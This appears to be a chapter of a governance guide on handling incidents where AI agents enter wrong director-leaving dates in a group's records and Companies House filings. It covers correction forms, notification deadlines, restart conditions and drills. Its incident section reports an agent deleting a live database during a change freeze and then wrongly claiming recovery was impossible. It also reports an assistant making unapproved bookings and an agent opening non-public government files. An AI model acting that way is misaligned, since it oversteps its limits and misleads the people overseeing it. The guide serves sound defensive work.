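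The filing program holds a notice only until the change takes effect. That date, 14 September, has passed, so the program sends nine notices on Wednesday and will send the other three at 09:00 on Thursday. Companies House accepts seven of the nine on Wednesday. The program also calculates the deadline from the wrong date, so its screen shows 28 September.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday 08:45 | The assistant secretary reads the nightly comparison, which lists nine end dates that differ from the list of decisions. She pauses the agents and phones the company secretary. |
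| 08:52 | The head of corporate systems halts the filing program, with three notices still in its queue. |
| 09:05 | The company secretary grades the incident as critical and calls the chair of the audit committee. |
| 09:10 | The head of corporate systems disables the agents' accounts and copies the logs, memory, queue and minutes. |
| 09:40 | The team finds 12 wrong entries in the entity management system. It marks them "under correction" and blocks automatic copying. Seven notices have been accepted, and two have no result yet. |
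| 10:00 | The treasurer phones the bank. |
| 10:45 | A search finds 17 other changes made from the new template. All 17 dates are right, because those changes took effect at the meeting. |
| 11:15 | The assistant secretary enters 3 September for all 12 companies from Marsh's letter, and a colleague checks each entry. |
| 12:00 | Companies House has now accepted the other two notices, so nine need replacing. The team cancels the three in the queue and files them by hand with the right date. |
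| 14:30 | The team finishes nine replacement notices and gives them to a courier. |
| 16:00 | The company secretary writes to all 12 boards and the audit committee. |
| Friday 10:30 | The courier delivers the replacements to Companies House in Cardiff. |

Halting the filing program at 08:52 stopped three false notices eight minutes before they would have been filed, but two others were already at the registry. The search at 10:45 also showed that nobody had noticed the template's fault because the meeting date happened to be the correct date in all 17 earlier changes.

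On Wednesday the treasurer told the bank that Marsh's authority had ended on 14 September. He now gives it the right date, confirms it in writing and asks for every instruction she gave after 3 September. The bank finds one, a payment of £38,000 from company 5 to a regular supplier on 9 September. Marsh was still an employee, working out her notice, and had not realised that she could no longer sign. The bank could probably rely on the mandate it held, so the payment is likely to stand, but company 5's board has to decide whether to approve it retrospectively. The board would not have learned of the payment if the group had quietly corrected the date.

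The letter to the boards should fit on one page and include the wrong and right dates, what the group has corrected, what remains wrong in public, and when the next update will come. The company secretary should write it herself, because the directors need an account from someone who can answer their questions. She should also use it to ask company 5's board for its decision.

### Replacing a notice that Companies House has accepted

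Companies House treats a document as "properly delivered" only if, among other things, its contents are factually accurate. Even if it accepts an inaccurate notice, the original duty to file continues, along with any liability for failing to meet it. The nine companies therefore still have to deliver correct notices by 17 September.

Companies House has two correction forms that are easy to confuse. Form RP04 adds a "second filing" beside the original. Companies House's *File a second filing of a document previously delivered (RP04)* (2014, updated January 2026) limits the form to very minor errors such as "Station Roaad". A wrong leaving date changes the meaning of the notice, so it needs RP01, the form for a replacement. Inform Direct's *How Do I Second File at Companies House Using the RP01 Form*, a software supplier's help page, applies the "trivial inaccuracy" test to RP01 as well. An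 agent that followed that page might conclude that it could not correct the date.

For each company, the team works through these steps:

1. Complete a new termination notice, form TM01, with 3 September as the date.
2. Complete form RP01, which identifies the original by its type and registration date and states who is replacing it.
3. Check whether the company belongs to PROOF, a scheme under which it has agreed to file certain documents only online. If it does, add consent form PR03.
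4. Deliver everything together and keep proof of delivery.

Only the company or whoever delivered the original document to Companies House may replace it. *Replacement of document not meeting requirements for proper delivery* (Companies House, form RP01, August 2026) warns that everything on the form will appear on the public record, so the team should not explain the agent's mistake there.

The sources disagree about whether a company can file a replacement online. Companies House's general guidance, last updated in March 2024, allows replacements only on paper. According to the August 2026 form, companies can upload "certain forms", and Inform Direct lists four types of filing that can be replaced online, including a director's appointment but not a termination. The team should check on the day and use paper if in doubt. Under the 2024 guidance, a hand delivery to Cardiff counts as received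 once it goes through the post box at the main entrance, so a courier delivery on Friday morning would meet the deadline.

The public register will take longer to change. Companies House (2026) warns in its guidance on correcting dates of birth that a correction may take up to 20 working days. If the same applies here, the wrong date could stay on the register until 15 October. Afterwards the registrar may remove the original notice or leave it visible, and must add a note that the company has replaced it.

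Until then, the comparison will report nine mismatches every night. The group can mark them as known for 20 working days, after which the alerts resume automatically. The group must also prevent the link with Companies House from copying the 14 September date back into its records.

### Deciding on a restart

Each mistake in the Marsh case looks small. The template printed a misleading date, somebody left out the letter, the date limits were too wide, and the approver saw a passage that seemed to match. A group that only told its agent not to use meeting dates would leave the other weaknesses in place. Such combinations appear to be common. Telukunta and colleagues examined documented failures of working agents and judged that 82% spread across more than one level, for example from a single agent to the people supervising it. That figure relies on their own classification and covers only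 failures that became public.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest investigating incidents with Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes across the whole system, not only in the part that failed. They also recommend reducing an agent's autonomy and access after failures. Restarting an agent after a critical incident should require recommendations from both the company secretary and the system owner, and agreement from the chair of the audit committee.

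The Palmer group might set these conditions:

- The software refuses any resignation that arrives without the director's letter.
- The agents pass a test on new cases, including ones where the meeting and leaving dates differ.
- The system owner issues new keys, and someone checks that the old ones no longer work.
- For a month, the agents handle no more than five director changes a day.
- The filing program holds every notice until the next nightly comparison has passed it.

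The last condition would have stopped all 12 notices. It takes up one of the 14 days allowed for filing, and staff can file by hand when less than a day remains. The group can restart the agents before Companies House finishes its corrections, because the agents are not involved in them.

### Why a disclosure is different

Suppose the agent had read Marsh's letter, which mentioned an illness, and attached it to an email to 12 finance managers. The group could delete the message from its own servers within minutes, but the managers who had opened it would still know about the illness, and some might have forwarded it.

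The response to a disclosure aims to limit its spread, because a correction can replace a wrong date but can't make people forget a fact they have learned. The group asks each recipient to delete the letter and confirm in writing whether they read, copied or forwarded it. If the disclosure could seriously affect Marsh, the group then tells her what the recipients learned so that she can protect herself.

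If privileged legal advice leaks, promptly asking for its return may help to preserve the privilege, so the company should tell its lawyers at once. If a listed company has been delaying the announcement of inside information and can no longer keep it confidential, it must announce the information as soon as possible.

### Who must be told, and by when

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
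| UK and EU GDPR, Article 33: tell the data protection regulator | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| UK and EU GDPR, Article 34: tell the people affected | A breach likely to create a high risk for them | Without undue delay |
| UK Market Abuse Regulation, Article 17: announce to the market | Inside information that directly concerns a listed company, unless it may delay the announcement | As soon as possible |
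| US Form 8-K, Item 1.05: disclose to investors | A US-reporting company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | Four business days after that decision, which it must make without unreasonable delay |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, Article 19: tell the financial regulator | A financial firm classifies a technology incident as major | First notice within 4 hours of classification and normally within 24 hours of awareness; second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after the second |
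| EU AI Act, Article 73: the provider tells the market surveillance authority | A serious incident involving a high-risk system, such as serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Immediately after establishing a likely link, and within 15 days of awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

These deadlines start at different moments. The 72 hours for a data breach start when the group learns of it, and they include weekends. If it learns of a leak at 08:45 on a Thursday, it has until 08:45 on Sunday. The four business days for a US company start only when it decides that the incident is material, though it can't delay that decision to gain time.

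Under the AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty does not apply to the Palmer group's agents, which are not high-risk because they only work on company records.

The 12 wrong dates probably trigger none of these duties. They are inaccurate personal data, but a breach under the GDPR requires a failure of security, and the likely harm to Marsh is slight. The group should record that reasoning the same day. The emailed letter would be much more serious, because it disclosed health information. A contract may also require faster notice than the law does, so the team should check loan agreements, bank mandates and insurance policies.

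Some of these rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the EU's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the regulator only for high-risk breaches. Banking associations asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05. A company should check the table against the law at least once a year.

### Three real incidents

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI agent putting a false entry in a statutory company register or corrupting a regulated firm's accounts. This is weak evidence of safety, because few companies let agents do this work, and those that have had an incident may not have had to disclose it. The three cases below come from other fields, but their lessons about response also apply here.

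In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the SaaStr network for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones.

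A response team should therefore never rely on the agent's account of what it can recover, and should first try the backup on a separate copy. Restoring a whole database also erases every legitimate change made since the backup, so for 12 wrong dates it would do more harm than correcting them one by one.

An Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notice describes a smaller case, which ABC News reported in August 2026. An AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

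Here the person harmed was a stranger to the agent's user. Cancelling the user's booking would not give the other customer her place back. Only the gym could do that, and by then somebody else might have taken the place. After an incident in company records, the team should likewise ask who else lost something. For instance, if company 5's payment to its supplier is in doubt, the supplier needs to know.

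OpenAI responded slowly to an intrusion by one of its agents, even after it had found the problem. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts released to Australia's parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending opened non-public files on a government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

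| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email telling the government, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to someone reading it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and senior cyber security officials | Nine days |

Better detection would have shortened only the first interval. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread until the daily check. A company should keep the names and telephone numbers of contacts at its bank, regulators, insurer and suppliers, and should phone them before writing. It also needs to be easy to reach, because a warning about its own agent may come from outside the company.

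OpenAI reported "no evidence of patient records being accessed" in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The strength of such a statement depends on how thorough the search was. A company that makes a similar statement to its bank should explain which records it searched, what period the search covered and whether any logs were missing.

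OpenAI later changed its monitoring. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now sounds if a model under test uses the internet in an unplanned way. He said this alarm led to a 48-hour notice to New South Wales about another unauthorised access. That claim comes from OpenAI, but it suggests the earlier delay was avoidable.

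Infobae also reports that Australia will make AI companies disclose such behaviour immediately, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

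### Rehearsing the response

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to test their incident response plans and teams regularly. Telukunta and colleagues recommend fault-injection drills, in which engineers deliberately cause a failure to see whether the safeguards work. The Palmer group can combine the two in a half-day exercise twice a year.

An internal auditor runs the exercise on a test copy of the systems, with no connection to Companies House or the bank. She plants 15 wrong dates. Twelve come from one set of minutes, and the other three have the same cause but belong to another director. Some of the notices are "accepted", some are "sent, result unknown" and some are still in the queue. The team knows the month of the exercise but not the day.

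She then adds complications. The company secretary is on a flight, so her deputy has to take charge. The agent reports that nobody can reverse its changes. At 11:00 a colleague playing the bank asks whether it should honour a payment that the departed director has just signed. An hour later, the team learns that the agent has also emailed a confidential letter to an outsider.

| What to measure | Possible target |
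|---|---|
| Time from the first alert to a person responding | 15 minutes in office hours |
| Time from that response to the last outgoing notice | 10 minutes |
| Wrong dates found, out of the 15 planted | All 15 |
| People and systems found that had received a wrong date | At least 90%, including every bank |
| Evidence saved before anyone changed a record | Every item on the checklist |
| Records correct at the end, checked against the signed papers | All |
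| Notification deadlines identified, with the right starting time | All |
| Time to reach a named person at the bank by phone | 30 minutes |
| Steps that only one person could do | None |

The auditor should report each measure separately, because a team can respond quickly and still miss false records. If the team stops the filing program in four minutes but finds only the 12 dates from the obvious set of meeting minutes, it will restart the agents with three false records still in place.

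Staff should make real phone calls during an incident exercise, so that they discover disconnected numbers before an actual incident. The treasurer can tell the bank's contact in advance to expect a test call. At least one exercise a year should start at 18:30 on a Friday, when the filing program is still running and most of the people who can stop it have gone home.
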